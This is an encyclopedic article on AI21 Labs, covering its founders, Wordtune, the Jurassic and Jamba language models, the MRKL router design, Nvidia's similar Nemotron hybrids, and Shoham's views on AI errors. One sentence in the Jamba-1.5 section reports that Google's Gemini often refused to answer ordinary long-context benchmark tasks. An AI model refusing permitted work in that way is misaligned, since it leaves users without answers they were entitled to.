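# AI21 Labs: its founders, language models and business strategy

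## The founders, Wordtune and the Jurassic models

AI21 Labs is an Israeli artificial intelligence company based in Tel Aviv. Yoav Shoham, Ori Goshen and Amnon Shashua founded it in 2017. Its first product was Wordtune, a writing assistant released in 2020. From 2021 it sold access to its own language models, first the Jurassic series and later Jamba. It later built Maestro, a system that plans and checks the work of language models. Investors valued the company at $1.4 billion in 2023. In May 2026 it stopped selling models and cut its staff from 180 to about 70. Calcalist reported in July that Shashua was leaving the company (*Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years*).

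### Three founders and a thesis

Shoham studied at the Technion in Haifa, took his doctorate at Yale and then spent 30 years at Stanford, where he founded the AI Index, an annual report that tracks progress in AI. Alongside his academic work, he started TradingDynamics, which the software firm Ariba bought, and Katango and Timeful, both of which Google bought. He worked at Google for two years as a principal scientist.

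Goshen served in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence arm of the Israeli military. In 2007 he joined Fring, which made one of the first apps for free calls over the internet, and he later co-founded Crowdx, which analysed network data for phone companies. Shashua is a professor of computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and by far the best known of the three in business. In 1999 he co-founded Mobileye on the idea that a single camera, with software to interpret the picture, could help a driver avoid accidents. Intel paid $15.3 billion for it in 2017, according to Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua*, and the company returned to the stock market in 2022.

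Back in Israel, Shoham had started WeCode, a programme that trains programmers from under-represented groups. One of its participants suggested that he meet her boyfriend, Goshen. The two men then invited Shashua, whom Shoham knew from Stanford. Shoham recalled in a 2026 Calcalist interview, *Both the utopia and apocalypse scenarios ignore AI's limitations*, that Shashua agreed on condition that he would take an active part and not merely invest. Goshen is now chief executive and Shoham is chairman.

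The founders began with a view about AI and no particular product in mind. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples, had proved very good at finding patterns. Goshen says in Pitango's *Founder Story* (2025) that the three believed pattern-finding was only half of what an intelligent system needs, and that the other half was reasoning by explicit rules, the older "symbolic" kind of AI. They wanted to combine the two, an approach researchers call neuro-symbolic. They also chose to work on language when most of the field was focused on images, because they thought language was closer to how people reason and decide.

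In *Language models that reason*, a short outlook for 2022, Shoham argued that engineers would have to add symbols and the rules for handling them to language models, because these would not emerge from the statistics inside a trained network. The large models of the day could add two-digit numbers without having been trained to do so, but they produced nonsense when asked for 1,123 plus 5,813. Shoham did not find this surprising, since people don't learn addition from examples alone either, but are taught the principle. By 2026 he was summarizing his view by calling language models "necessary but not sufficient" for a reliable product.

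Most of these statements date from years after 2017, and founders often make their own history sound neater than it was. But the idea goes back at least to the first product, Wordtune. In 2020, Shoham described its technology as combining neural networks with an older kind of AI that stores words and their meanings as a graph.

### Language models in brief

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text. A token is usually a word or part of a word, and each model has a fixed list of them, called its vocabulary. Given the words "the cat sat on the", the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. By repeating this step, it can write a summary or answer a question.

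Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called parameters, until its predictions improve. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. Some developers release models with open weights, meaning they publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run the model. AI21 kept the parameters of its Jurassic models private and sold access to the models over the internet.

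Nearly all large language models of the period used a design called the Transformer, a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares every token with the earlier ones and calculates how relevant each earlier one is. In "the trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", attention can carry information about the trophy to the word "it". Each layer passes its result to the next, and the last produces the prediction. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once.

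Training favours likely text without checking whether it is true, and a false statement can be very likely. When a model presents a falsehood as fact, it is usually called a hallucination.

### Wordtune

AI21 launched Wordtune on 27 October 2020 as an extension for the Chrome browser. When a user highlighted a sentence in Gmail, Google Docs or Twitter, the software suggested several rewordings. In *Startup cofounded by A.I. heavy hitters debuts editing tool*, Kahn (2020) demonstrated it with a line from Donald Trump's 2016 campaign: "I know words. I have the best words." Wordtune's formal version was "I am a master wordsmith and possess an impressive vocabulary", and a plainer one was "I have a wonderfully rich vocabulary".

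Trump's two sentences contain no errors, so a grammar checker would leave them unchanged, but Wordtune replaced nearly all the words while keeping the meaning. It also differed from Google's Smart Compose, which predicts the rest of a sentence to save typing. In its press release, AI21 promised "a co-writer, not just a copyeditor". The distinction was less clear than that suggests. A Grammarly spokesperson pointed out at the time that Grammarly also proposed stronger words and better sentence structure, and Quillbot, from a Chicago start-up, could already paraphrase whole paragraphs.

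Wordtune rewrote sentences for free. For $9.99 a month, subscribers could also make a sentence longer, shorter, more formal or more casual, or get help finding a word they couldn't quite recall. Axios' *A new AI aims to be a ghostwriter in the machine* (2020), which reported these terms, also described how such a tool might polish misinformation or help plagiarists hide their sources.

Wordtune and Wordtune Read, a companion product that summarised long documents, together reached more than 3 million users, according to *Founder Spotlight*, a profile published by the investor Walden Catalyst. Users included students, journalists and people writing English as a second language. But many competitors entered the market, and AI21 later shifted its focus from consumers to companies.

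AI21 had already been training models for some time. One early system, HAIM, had 1.5 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-2. The user supplied an opening and a few "waypoint" sentences for later in the text, and the model wrote what came between them. Shoham reasoned that the fixed sentences would keep the prose from drifting into nonsense. HAIM never became a product, but it was a small example of the company's thesis that a statistical model should be held to something a person has fixed in advance.

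### Jurassic-1

In August 2021 AI21 released Jurassic-1 as a competitor to GPT-3, the OpenAI model that had set the standard a year earlier. Jurassic-1 came in two sizes, J1-Large with about 7 billion parameters and J1-Jumbo with 178 billion, slightly more than GPT-3's 175 billion. AI21 Labs' *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models* described Jumbo as the largest model any company had made generally available to developers. Anyone could sign up and start immediately, and customers could train a custom version on as few as 50 to 100 examples.

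*Jurassic-1* (Lieber, Sharir and colleagues, 2021), the technical paper, describes two departures from GPT-3. One is the shape of the network. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, meaning that it represents each token inside a layer by 12,288 numbers. Jumbo has 76 layers and a width of 13,824. The choice followed a 2020 theory, which Shashua co-authored, that each parameter count has a best depth, beyond which extra layers add little. Under the theory, the best depth for 175 billion parameters was around 80 layers. The team chose 76 so that the work would divide evenly among the processors.

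A shallow, wide network also runs faster than a deep, narrow one of equal size, because a computer has to run layers one after another but can do much of the work within each layer in parallel. On the same hardware, Lieber and colleagues measured a speed gain of only 1.5% in training but up to 23% in generating text.

The vocabulary was the larger change. GPT-3 has about 50,000 tokens, all of them words or fragments of words, while Jurassic-1 has about 250,000, including names and whole phrases such as "National Public Radio" and "marketing campaign". If each ordinary word is one token and the full stop is ignored, the sentence "National Public Radio covered the marketing campaign" takes seven tokens with a vocabulary of single words, but four when the two phrases are single tokens. Since the model must run through all its layers once for every token it generates, it produces the sentence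 in four steps instead of seven. Attention also takes less computation, because seven tokens make 21 pairs of a token with an earlier one, and four tokens make only six.

Ordinary text has fewer stock phrases, so the average saving was smaller. Lieber and colleagues counted 0.163 tokens per byte of English text, 28% fewer than GPT-3's 0.227. Their context window of 2,048 tokens therefore held 39% more text than the same window in GPT-3. They put the combined speed-up from the vocabulary and the model's shape at nearly 1.8 times, though multiplying their figures gives about 1.7. Storing the larger vocabulary took 3.6 billion extra parameters, about 2% of the model.

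On ten standard tests of reading and common sense, with no worked examples in the prompt, Jumbo and GPT-3 both averaged 66.7%. Each did better on some tests, but most of the differences mean little. GPT-3 led by 50.2% to 48.1% on one set of school science questions, but the team found that changing the label "Question:" to "Q:" or adding a line break could move Jumbo's score on the same questions between 47.5% and 49.7%. Jumbo's biggest lead, of more than five points, was on a test with only 277 items. AI21 also could not be certain which size of GPT-3 it had tested, because it used OpenAI's paid service, which did not disclose model sizes, and inferred the model from its scores.

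Jurassic-1 outperformed GPT-3 at plain text prediction on 16 of 19 collections of documents. Users can show a model what to do by putting solved examples in the prompt, and Jurassic-1's compact vocabulary also allowed more of these to fit in its window. On two classification tasks with many categories, the extra examples raised accuracy well above what GPT-3's window allowed, although the team compared only the small models of each family in this test.

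AI21 had matched the leading model of 2020 with one that was cheaper to run. *New GPT-3 competitor*, a 2021 forum post, remarked that earlier trends had pointed to a successor at least ten times the size of GPT-3, and that Jurassic-1 did not go much beyond GPT-3. That criticism is fair with regard to capability, but a faster model of equal quality was still worth having for a small company that had to pay for every token it served.

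AI21 was more open about bias in its paper than with the press. It declined to tell a reporter what it had done about prejudice in the model's output, according to VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3*. In the paper, Lieber and colleagues acknowledged that Jurassic-1 was more likely to link "doctor" with "he" and "nurse" with "she". Jumbo scored 60.7 and GPT-3 62.0 on a standard test of stereotypes, where 50 is neutral, but the researchers warned against drawing strong conclusions from the difference.

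### Jurassic-2

AI21 released Jurassic-2 in 2023, after ChatGPT had changed what people expected of language models. It could follow plain instructions, whereas Jurassic-1 continued a text, so a user who wanted a summary had to write a prompt that a summary would naturally follow. Jurassic-2 also handled Spanish, French, German, Portuguese, Italian and Dutch, ran up to 30% faster and had training data up to mid-2022. Alongside it, AI21 sold ready-made services for single tasks such as paraphrasing and summarising, which used Wordtune's models.

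AI21 Labs' *Announcing Jurassic-2 and Task-Specific APIs* reported that Jurassic-2 ranked second on HELM, a broad set of tests from Stanford, with a win rate of 86.8%. The win rate is roughly the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models that a model wins. AI21 ran the tests itself, and the ranking was out of date within months.

A year later, in its answers to a Stanford survey of openness among AI developers, Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), the company reported that Jurassic-2 had 60 billion parameters, a third as many as Jumbo, and was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, four times as many as Jurassic-1. That is about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for Jurassic-1. AI21 had stopped competing on size and used its computing budget to train a smaller model, which is also cheaper to run, on more text. It trained the model first to predict the next token, then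 on instructions with example answers, and finally on ratings from human judges. The company also told Stanford that it had not filtered harmful content out of the training data.

### MRKL and Jurassic-X

None of this addressed the founding thesis. Both Jurassic generations were statistical models in the style of GPT-3 and shared its weakness at arithmetic. In May 2022, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) tried to address this weakness in *MRKL Systems*, a paper whose 17 authors included both Shoham and Shashua. MRKL, pronounced "miracle", stands for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language.

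Karpas and colleagues pointed out that a language model has no access to information from after its training, such as today's exchange rate, or to private data, such as a company's client list, and that it is unreliable at exact reasoning. Further training on one task can fix a weakness at that task but makes the model less versatile, and nobody can afford to keep a separate giant model for every task. They proposed leaving the model unchanged and surrounding it with other programs, which they called experts. A router, itself a small neural network, would sit in front of the experts.

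Jurassic-X was AI21's working version. If a user types "How much is 1,123 plus 5,813?", the router classifies the request as arithmetic and selects the calculator. The calculator cannot process an English sentence, so the router also extracts the two numbers and the operation and passes them on as 1123 + 5813. The system then gives the result, 6,936, to the user or passes it to another module for a further step. *Neural Nets + Rules = Truer Text*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes the process for a question about a historical event. One program finds the relevant Wikipedia articles, another picks out the best passages, and Jurassic-1 composes an answer using those passages. If no expert fits, the request goes straight to the language model.

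The design lets engineers add an expert without affecting the others, since only the router needs retraining. The system can also explain some of its answers by tracing them to an expert, such as the calculator that returned a sum of 6,936.

The paper's experiments test the difficult step, extraction. The team left the parameters of the 7-billion-parameter J1-Large unchanged and trained only ten artificial tokens that go in front of every question. In the first experiment, the team trained the tokens on 40 problems with single-digit numbers and tested on numbers of up to nine digits. For comparison, the team quoted OpenAI's published results for GPT-3, which worked out the sums unaided.

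| Digits in each number | Jurassic-X, addition | GPT-3, addition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 80.4% |
| 4 | 100% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 9.3% |

Jurassic-X kept 100% accuracy on addition up to nine digits, and did equally well on multiplication except for 98% at six digits. The comparison with GPT-3 is a little unfair, because copying two long numbers into a calculator is much easier than adding them, but Jurassic-X was designed to replace the harder task with the easier one.

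The router did less well in other experiments. A router trained on numerals got only 15.6% right when the numbers were written as words ("twenty seven plus thirteen"), while one trained on words got 98.7% right on numerals. A router trained on addition was almost perfect on subtraction and multiplication but got only 47.7% of divisions right. In the last experiment, a router trained on problems with one operation was tested on problems with two. It scored above 90% on 11 of the 16 combinations, but only 1% on questions of the form "What is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8?"

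These failures all occur in the hand-over to the calculator, which itself does not err. They suggest that the system was reliable for the kinds of phrasing its trainers had included but could fail badly just outside them. Karpas and colleagues were more optimistic, concluding that "there is no free lunch, but that lunch is in many cases affordable". By this they meant that generating enough varied examples for each expert makes the router reliable. When numbers were written as words, their trained router got 98% of nine-digit additions right, while the same model with ten examples in its prompt and no training got none right. The method is clearly workable for a calculator, but the examples would have to cover many more cases for an expert with hundreds of functions and users who phrase requests as they please.

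The MRKL design has held up better than Shoham's prediction that reasoning would not emerge from training. Neural networks have since become far better at arithmetic and at reasoning in general. Language models now routinely hand sums to a calculator and questions to a search engine, and researchers still cite MRKL as an early example. *Think in Strategies, Act with Tools* (2026) does so in its work on agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps.

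AI21 itself was slow to build on MRKL. It piloted Jurassic-X with a few partners, then released Jurassic-2 the next year without MRKL. Goshen confirmed the omission to VentureBeat (*Generative AI LLMs set to enter the Jurassic-2 era with AI21 Labs*) but hinted that later models would draw on its ideas. AI21 eventually brought the router back in Maestro, but with its next model it tried to make the language model itself more efficient on long texts.

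## How the Jamba models combine two designs

AI21 released Jamba in March 2024. It combines the Transformer with a newer design, the state-space model, to process long texts faster and with less memory. A bank with questions about a loan agreement may have to give a model hundreds of pages at once, and at that length a Transformer becomes slow and needs a lot of memory.

### Attention and state-space models

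For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The layer compares the new token's query with each earlier token's key, and the closer the match, the more of that earlier token's value it passes on. Doubling the length of a text takes about four times as many comparisons. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software stores them in memory. This key-value cache grows with every token.

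A state-space model (SSM) reads the text in order and keeps only a summary of it, the state, which always has the same size. In the simplest form, each layer makes two calculations per token:

- new state = A × old state + B × input
- output = C × new state

The input is the list of numbers that represents the current token, and training sets the values of A, B and C. Suppose the state is a single number, A is 0.5, B is 1, and the inputs are 8, 0 and 0. The state is 8 after the first token, 4 after the second and 2 after the third. The first token's effect on the state shrinks at the same rate whether the token was a person's name or a comma.

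Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023, makes the update depend on the input. Each layer computes B, C and a step size from the current token, and the step size controls how far A shrinks the old state. In the example, a Mamba layer could keep the state close to 8 through two unimportant tokens, or erase almost all of it at the start of a new topic. Mamba is also more efficient to train than older recurrent networks, which kept a state of fixed size too but had to process each training text one token at a time.

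A state of fixed size cannot hold every detail of a long text. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon et al., 2024), led by the chipmaker Nvidia, tested this with made-up phone books. The researchers gave each model a list of names and numbers, then asked for one person's number. A Transformer with 8 billion parameters was right almost every time, up to its training length of 4,096 tokens. Mamba and its successor Mamba-2, at about the same size, began to make mistakes beyond roughly 500 tokens. Their wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places, so the state seems to have held an approximate copy of the list. Naming the person before showing the phone book helped, but the Mamba models still failed on longer lists.

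### The first Jamba

*Jamba* (Lieber, Lenz and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with four blocks of eight layers each. In every block, one layer uses attention and seven use Mamba, so only 4 of the 32 layers need a key-value cache.

After the attention or Mamba step, each layer has a network that processes every token separately. In every second layer, Jamba replaces this network with a mixture of experts (MoE), a set of 16 parallel sub-networks. For each token, a small router scores all 16, and only the two with the highest scores run. (These experts are parts of the neural network, unlike the calculators and search programs called experts in MRKL.) Jamba has 52 billion parameters, but only about 12 billion are active for any one token. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may use different experts, so all 52 billion parameters must stay loaded. At one byte each,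 they take up 52 GB, which fits on a single processor with 80 GB of memory.

Jamba needs a smaller cache than a comparable Transformer because only four of its 32 layers use attention. An attention layer stores keys and values for each token in 8 parallel sets, called key-value heads. Each key or value in a head consists of 128 numbers of 2 bytes each, so a layer needs 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes per token. A text of 256K tokens (262,144) therefore takes 1 GB in each attention layer. A Transformer with 32 such layers needs 32 GB, the figure Lieber and colleagues give for Mixtral, an open-weight MoE model from the French company Mistral. Jamba's four attention layers need 4 GB. Its 28 Mamba layers also store states, but those don't grow with the text.

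A smaller cache also makes the model faster to serve, because one processor can handle more requests at once. Lieber and colleagues found that Jamba produced three times as many tokens per second as Mixtral on a single processor with prompts of 8K tokens. Mixtral ran out of memory at a batch of 16 requests. Jamba was also three times as fast with one request of 128K tokens spread over four processors. The two models ran at similar speeds on single short requests.

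Jamba's answers were about as good as Mixtral's or slightly worse. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Jamba scored 87.1% and Mixtral 86.7%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Jamba scored 67.4% and Mixtral 70.6%. The team also reported a higher average than Mixtral on five sets of questions about long documents, but there is almost no difference between the averages of the scores in its table, 0.436 for Jamba and 0.434 for Mixtral.

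Lieber and colleagues list several earlier attempts by others to mix attention with state-space layers, most of them small. The largest, StripedHyena, had 7 billion parameters and performed worse than a Transformer of the same size. AI21 called Jamba the first "production-grade" hybrid, which was a reasonable claim given its size and quality. The company published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, but this first version had not been trained to follow instructions, and the team warned against using it with customers.

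### Why a few attention layers are enough

To choose the design, the team ran ablations, experiments that change one part of a model and keep the rest fixed. It trained four models with 1.3 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens each. On an average of standard tests, the pure attention model scored 36.4 and the pure Mamba model 36.1. Two hybrids, one with three Mamba layers per attention layer and one with seven, both scored 37.2. AI21 chose seven because that version took less compute to run. In a second comparison, with 7 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens, the hybrid scored 36.6, pure attention 36.1 and pure Mamba 35.3.

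Those gaps are small, and on most tests pure Mamba looked nearly as good as attention. On three tests it did much worse:

| Model (1.3 billion parameters) | IMDB | QuAC | NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 84.1 | 27.9 | 45.8 |
| Mamba only | 48.8 | 20.2 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 90.9 | 26.6 | 43.7 |

In the IMDB test, the prompt contained film reviews, each labelled "Positive" or "Negative", and the model had to label a new one. Pure Mamba often answered "Very Good", "Funny" or "3/10" instead. Some of these were reasonable opinions of the film, but they didn't follow the format of the examples. The hybrid kept to the two labels, as the pure attention model did.

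Lieber and colleagues suggest that Mamba lacks induction heads, parts of an attention layer that find an earlier pattern in the text and copy what came after it. They found 12 such heads in the three attention layers of their small hybrid. In one IMDB prompt, just before the model answered, one of these heads put most of its weight on the labels in the examples. The team called this evidence anecdotal and their explanation a hypothesis.

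The Nvidia-led study supports part of it. MMLU questions offer four answers labelled A to D. After 1.1 trillion tokens of training, and with five worked examples in the prompt, Mamba-2 scored 29.2%, not far above guessing, while the Transformer scored 46.3%. Waleffe and colleagues then removed the lettered options and measured the probability each model gave to the text of each answer. The scores became 38.2% and 39.2%, so Mamba-2 had the knowledge but had trouble connecting it to a letter. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the gap on the ordinary version shrank to 1.4 points. AI21's small models had seen only 250 billion tokens, so short training may partly explain their trouble with format. The phone-book failures, however, persisted even after 3.5 trillion tokens.

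Adding attention fixed both problems. Waleffe and colleagues built a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers and 4 attention layers. They trained it on the same data as their Transformer, so the comparison is fairer than AI21's with Mixtral. The hybrid did better on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. The researchers predicted it would generate tokens up to eight times as fast as the Transformer on long texts. A version adapted to 128K tokens found the right number in phone books of more than 150K tokens. It did less well on three tasks that required combining several documents.

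In AI21's tests, adding experts to the 7-billion-parameter hybrid raised its average score from 36.6 to 38.1. Transformers normally need an extra signal that marks each token's position, but Jamba did about equally well without one, presumably because its Mamba layers read the tokens in order. At full size, numbers inside the Mamba layers grew so large that training became unstable, and the team had to add a step that rescales them.

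### Jamba-1.5

In August 2024 AI21 released two models that could follow instructions and hold a conversation. Jamba-1.5 Mini was the same size as the first Jamba. Jamba-1.5 Large had 398 billion parameters, 94 billion of them active, in nine blocks of eight layers. *Jamba-1.5* (2024), AI21's technical paper, reports that the Large model, with nine attention layers, needs a 9 GB cache for 256K tokens, compared with 80 GB for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

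The parameters of Large were a bigger problem than its cache. At the usual two bytes each, they take about 796 GB, while a standard server with eight 80 GB processors has 640 GB. AI21 compressed them with a method called ExpertsInt8. More than 90% of the parameters belong to the experts and the similar networks in the other layers, so the software stores these in one byte each and keeps the rest at two bytes, which reduces the total to roughly 440 GB. Just before each calculation, the processor converts the numbers it needs back to two bytes. The conversion adds almost no time, because the processor has only half as much data to fetch from memory. Unlike most other methods, ExpertsInt8 doesn't require hours of calibration on sample data, and it works on older processors that lack hardware for the rival 8-bit format, FP8. AI21 added it to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running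 models.

The team tried Mamba-2 but decided against it. Mamba-2 did better than the original Mamba on its own, but the original did better when combined with attention in tests on small models. Mamba-2's main advantage is that it can use a much larger state, and the team suspected that this matters less when attention layers can retrieve details from the whole text.

To measure how well the models used their long context windows, AI21 ran RULER, a set of 13 artificial tasks such as finding planted sentences, following a chain of variables and counting common words. The company took nearly all the rivals' scores from RULER's public results.

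| Model | 4K tokens | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.5 Large | 96.7 | 95.4 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| Jamba-1.5 Mini | 95.7 | 92.7 | 89.8 | 86.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.7 | 95.9 | 94.4 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 88.4 | 66.6 | – |
| Mistral Large 2 | 96.2 | 78.8 | 23.7 | – |

Jamba 1.5 Large's score fell by less than three points between the shortest and longest texts, while the scores of the two open-weight rivals fell far more by half that length. The comparison with Google's Gemini is less reliable, because AI21 measured Gemini's score of 65.1 itself, found that Gemini often refused to answer, and could not reproduce Google's good published results even at shorter lengths.

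The lead was smaller on questions about whole novels, which are closer to real use. Large beat Llama 3.1 70B by 80.4 to 78.2 on multiple-choice questions, but lost by 34.9 to 36.7 when it had to write its own answers. Mini was well ahead of the smaller Llama on both kinds of question.

Both models completed requests faster than similar models, especially long requests, although they produced slightly fewer tokens per second. Most of the time saved probably came from reading the prompt faster. Large was somewhat less capable than its competitors. It scored 80.0% on MMLU, compared with 83.6% for Llama 3.1 70B, and 71.3% on a programming test, compared with 92% for Mistral Large 2. *Long Context Gets Up to Speed*, a review from DeepLearning.AI, noted that Large trailed both rivals on nearly every benchmark.

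### From Jamba 1.6 to Jamba2

The next two versions kept the same sizes and 256K-token context window. AI21 (2025) announced that Jamba 1.6, released in March 2025, surpassed open models from Mistral, Meta and Cohere. Jamba 1.7 followed in July. AI21 reported on the model card that Large had improved from 0.758 to 0.832 on FACTS, which tests whether answers stick to a given document, and from 0.782 to 0.84 on an instruction-following test.

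Independent tests were much less favourable. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, combines tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and programming in one index. Its *Jamba 1.7 Large Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives the model an estimated score of 6, while the median for comparable open-weight models is 12. The comparison excludes reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, so Jamba was not at a disadvantage for lacking that step. Another Artificial Analysis listing rates 1.6 Large and 1.7 Large equally. The improvements AI21 measured may well be real, but they were too narrow to show up in that listing.

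The result on long texts is more damaging, since this was supposed to be Jamba's strength. Jamba 1.7 Large scored 19% on reasoning over long documents, according to Artificial Analysis scores reprinted in *Jamba 1.7 Large*, a page from Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models. RULER mostly tests finding and counting things in a long text. Drawing conclusions from the text is harder, and the small cache doesn't help with that.

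In October 2025 AI21 turned to small models with Jamba Reasoning 3B, which has 3 billion parameters. SiliconANGLE's *A121 Labs' Jamba Reasoning 3B is a powerful tiny model* (2025) reported that AI21 wanted it to run agents on users' own devices. The model did relatively well for its size, scoring 10 points against a median of 8 in Artificial Analysis' *Jamba Reasoning 3B Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. That score can't be compared with Large's 6 because the версions of the index differ. However, it wrote 32 million tokens to complete the tests, compared with 8.2 million for the median model, which offsets some of the savings from its small, efficient design.

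The small model did surprisingly well against the large one on some tests. Both scored 58% on a harder version of MMLU, and Opper's *Jamba Reasoning 3B* lists 52% for the small model on a test of following instructions, where 1.7 Large scored 35%. On long documents, the small model scored only 8%.

AI21 released the last Jamba models, Jamba2, in January 2026. AI21's documentation, *Jamba*, lists a Mini with 52 billion parameters and a smaller model with 3 billion, while Large stayed at version 1.7. AI21 offered Jamba2 Mini to businesses for precise answers without the extra computation of a reasoning model. In AI21's own tests, Mini did well at following instructions and keeping to source documents. The weights were again released under the Apache 2.0 licence, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Jamba* lists no sources for the training data. AI21 ended Jamba's development in May 2026.

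### Nvidia's Nemotron 3

By then Nvidia was building much stronger models from the same three parts. In December 2025 it announced Nemotron 3, a family of open-weight models in three sizes (NVIDIA, 2025). They consist mostly of alternating Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers, with a few attention layers in between. Like AI21, Nvidia chose this mix to limit the size of the key-value cache (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025).

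The largest, Nemotron 3 Ultra, appeared in June 2026 with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and a context window of 1 million tokens. According to its published dimensions, a Mamba-2 layer holds a state of 256 × 64 × 128 numbers, about 2.1 million, however long the text is. An attention layer stores 512 numbers per token, so its cache becomes larger than the Mamba-2 layer's state after 4,096 tokens and is about 250 times as large at 1 million.

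In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia reports that its Ultra model is about as accurate as leading open-weight models and much faster. With prompts of 8K tokens and answers of 64K, Ultra produced 4.8 times as many tokens per second as Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times as many as Qwen 3.5, two Chinese models. The hybrid design explains only part of this difference, because Nvidia ran Ultra on its own serving software and the others on vLLM, and the models also differ in size.

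How well a model uses a long context window still depends on its training. When Nvidia trained the newer Nemotron 3.5 Super on software tasks of up to 256K tokens, the model's RULER score at 1 million tokens dropped to 33.5. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a short extra round of training on longer texts brought it back to 81.0.

Nvidia does not credit AI21 with the design of Nemotron 3. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) traces the design to two of Nvidia's own earlier hybrids, to which the company added experts. But in their 2024 study, Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia described their mix of layers as similar to Jamba's and cited Jamba when they left out the position signal. The idea of combining the two designs also predates Jamba. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024), published a month earlier, found that small hybrids did as well as Transformers, or better, at picking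 up the rules of artificial languages from examples.

The hybrid design is unlikely to have caused Jamba's low scores. Nvidia's Ultra is also a hybrid and has fewer active parameters than Jamba Large, yet it performed about as well as the best open-weight models of its time. Training is a more likely explanation. Nvidia trained Ultra on 20 trillion tokens and then used more than ten specialised models to teach it reasoning and agent tasks, whereas AI21's own reasoning model had only 3 billion parameters.

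## The founders on unreliable AI and its risks, and the Maestro system

Jamba processed long texts more efficiently, but like every other language model it could still present falsehoods as fact. Shoham sees this as the main danger of AI. In *Yoav Shoham*, a March 2025 Globes interview, he said he worried less about AI being too smart than about it being "too dumb".

### Wrong 5% of the time

Shoham told Globes that a business that is brilliant 95% of the time and talks nonsense the other 5% is "dead". The errors appear in long, fluent answers, where readers easily miss them. He repeated the figures to Calcalist a year later and added that the harm an error does depends on what the AI is used for. Shoham sculpts as a hobby, and ChatGPT and Gemini had misled him with plausible arguments about a piece of stone. That did little harm, but deciding to operate on a patient based on false information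 could do great harm.

As evidence, both founders said that companies launch only 6% of their AI projects. Goshen blamed hallucinations and inconsistency for the rest not launching, according to Globes' *AI21 launches Maestro planning and orchestration system*. But in its press release, AI21 (2025) described the 6%, which comes from Amazon Web Services, as the share of organisations with a generative AI application in use. That figure counts organisations rather than projects, and it doesn't show why the other 94% had no application in use.

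Shoham was more generous about his own model, telling Globes that Jamba made "almost zero errors" for its business customers. That may be true if they asked easy questions, but Jamba's poor results in independent tests make the claim hard to believe in general.

Shoham applies the same reasoning to forecasts about society. He told Calcalist that people who expect AI to replace all programmers and people who expect it to destroy humanity both credit it with unlimited power. He disagrees with Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Shoham thinks nobody knows whether machines can compete with human intelligence, and he calls it "a stretch" to go from there to predicting the end of the human race. He expects machines mostly to extend what people can do over the next 20 years. In 200 years, he thinks, the question will be where the person ends and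 the machine begins.

However, if nobody knows whether machines will match people, nobody can rule out the dangers either. Shoham himself worries about what AI does well, not only about its stupidity. Its ability to imitate voices and faces "really scares" him, and he fears that people will lose the shared information on which liberal democracy depends.

### A definition of understanding

*Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) expresses the complaint about nonsense in mathematical terms. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, also worked with AI21. He and Shoham were dissatisfied with the debate over whether language models understand anything, because sceptics said the models lacked "semantics" or a "world model" without defining either term. Like Alan Turing in 1950, they proposed judging a machine only by its answers.

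In their definition, a subject is a set of questions, each with some probability of coming up. A scoring rule gives every answer a mark between 0 and 1, and an answer that gets 0 is "ridiculous". A person or machine understands the subject if two conditions hold:

- the average score is at least a passing grade, for example 0.7
- the probability of a ridiculous answer is below a tiny threshold, for example 0.001

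A system that answers 95% of questions perfectly and 5% ridiculously averages 0.95 but fails, while a system that scores a middling 0.75 on every question passes. "I don't know" can earn any score, depending on the question. It is a ridiculous answer to 1 + 1 but an excellent one to a problem that nobody has solved.

A tester can set the threshold by deciding how many questions the machine should get through without a ridiculous answer. If it should have a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions, the rate r of ridiculous answers must satisfy (1 − r)^100 ≥ 0.95, so r can be at most about 0.0005, or one answer in 2,000. Shoham's 5% of nonsense is a hundred times that. The one-in-2,000 standard is severe, and many competent people would probably fail it in their own jobs.

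Proving that a machine meets the standard takes many questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate that after 1,000 random questions without a ridiculous answer, the true rate of ridiculous answers could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. After 10,000, it is at most 0.03%, which meets the standard. If the machine gives three ridiculous answers, even 10,000 questions are too few. At $10 per answer, having people assess 10,000 answers costs $100,000, and the tester has to start again whenever the developer retrains the model.

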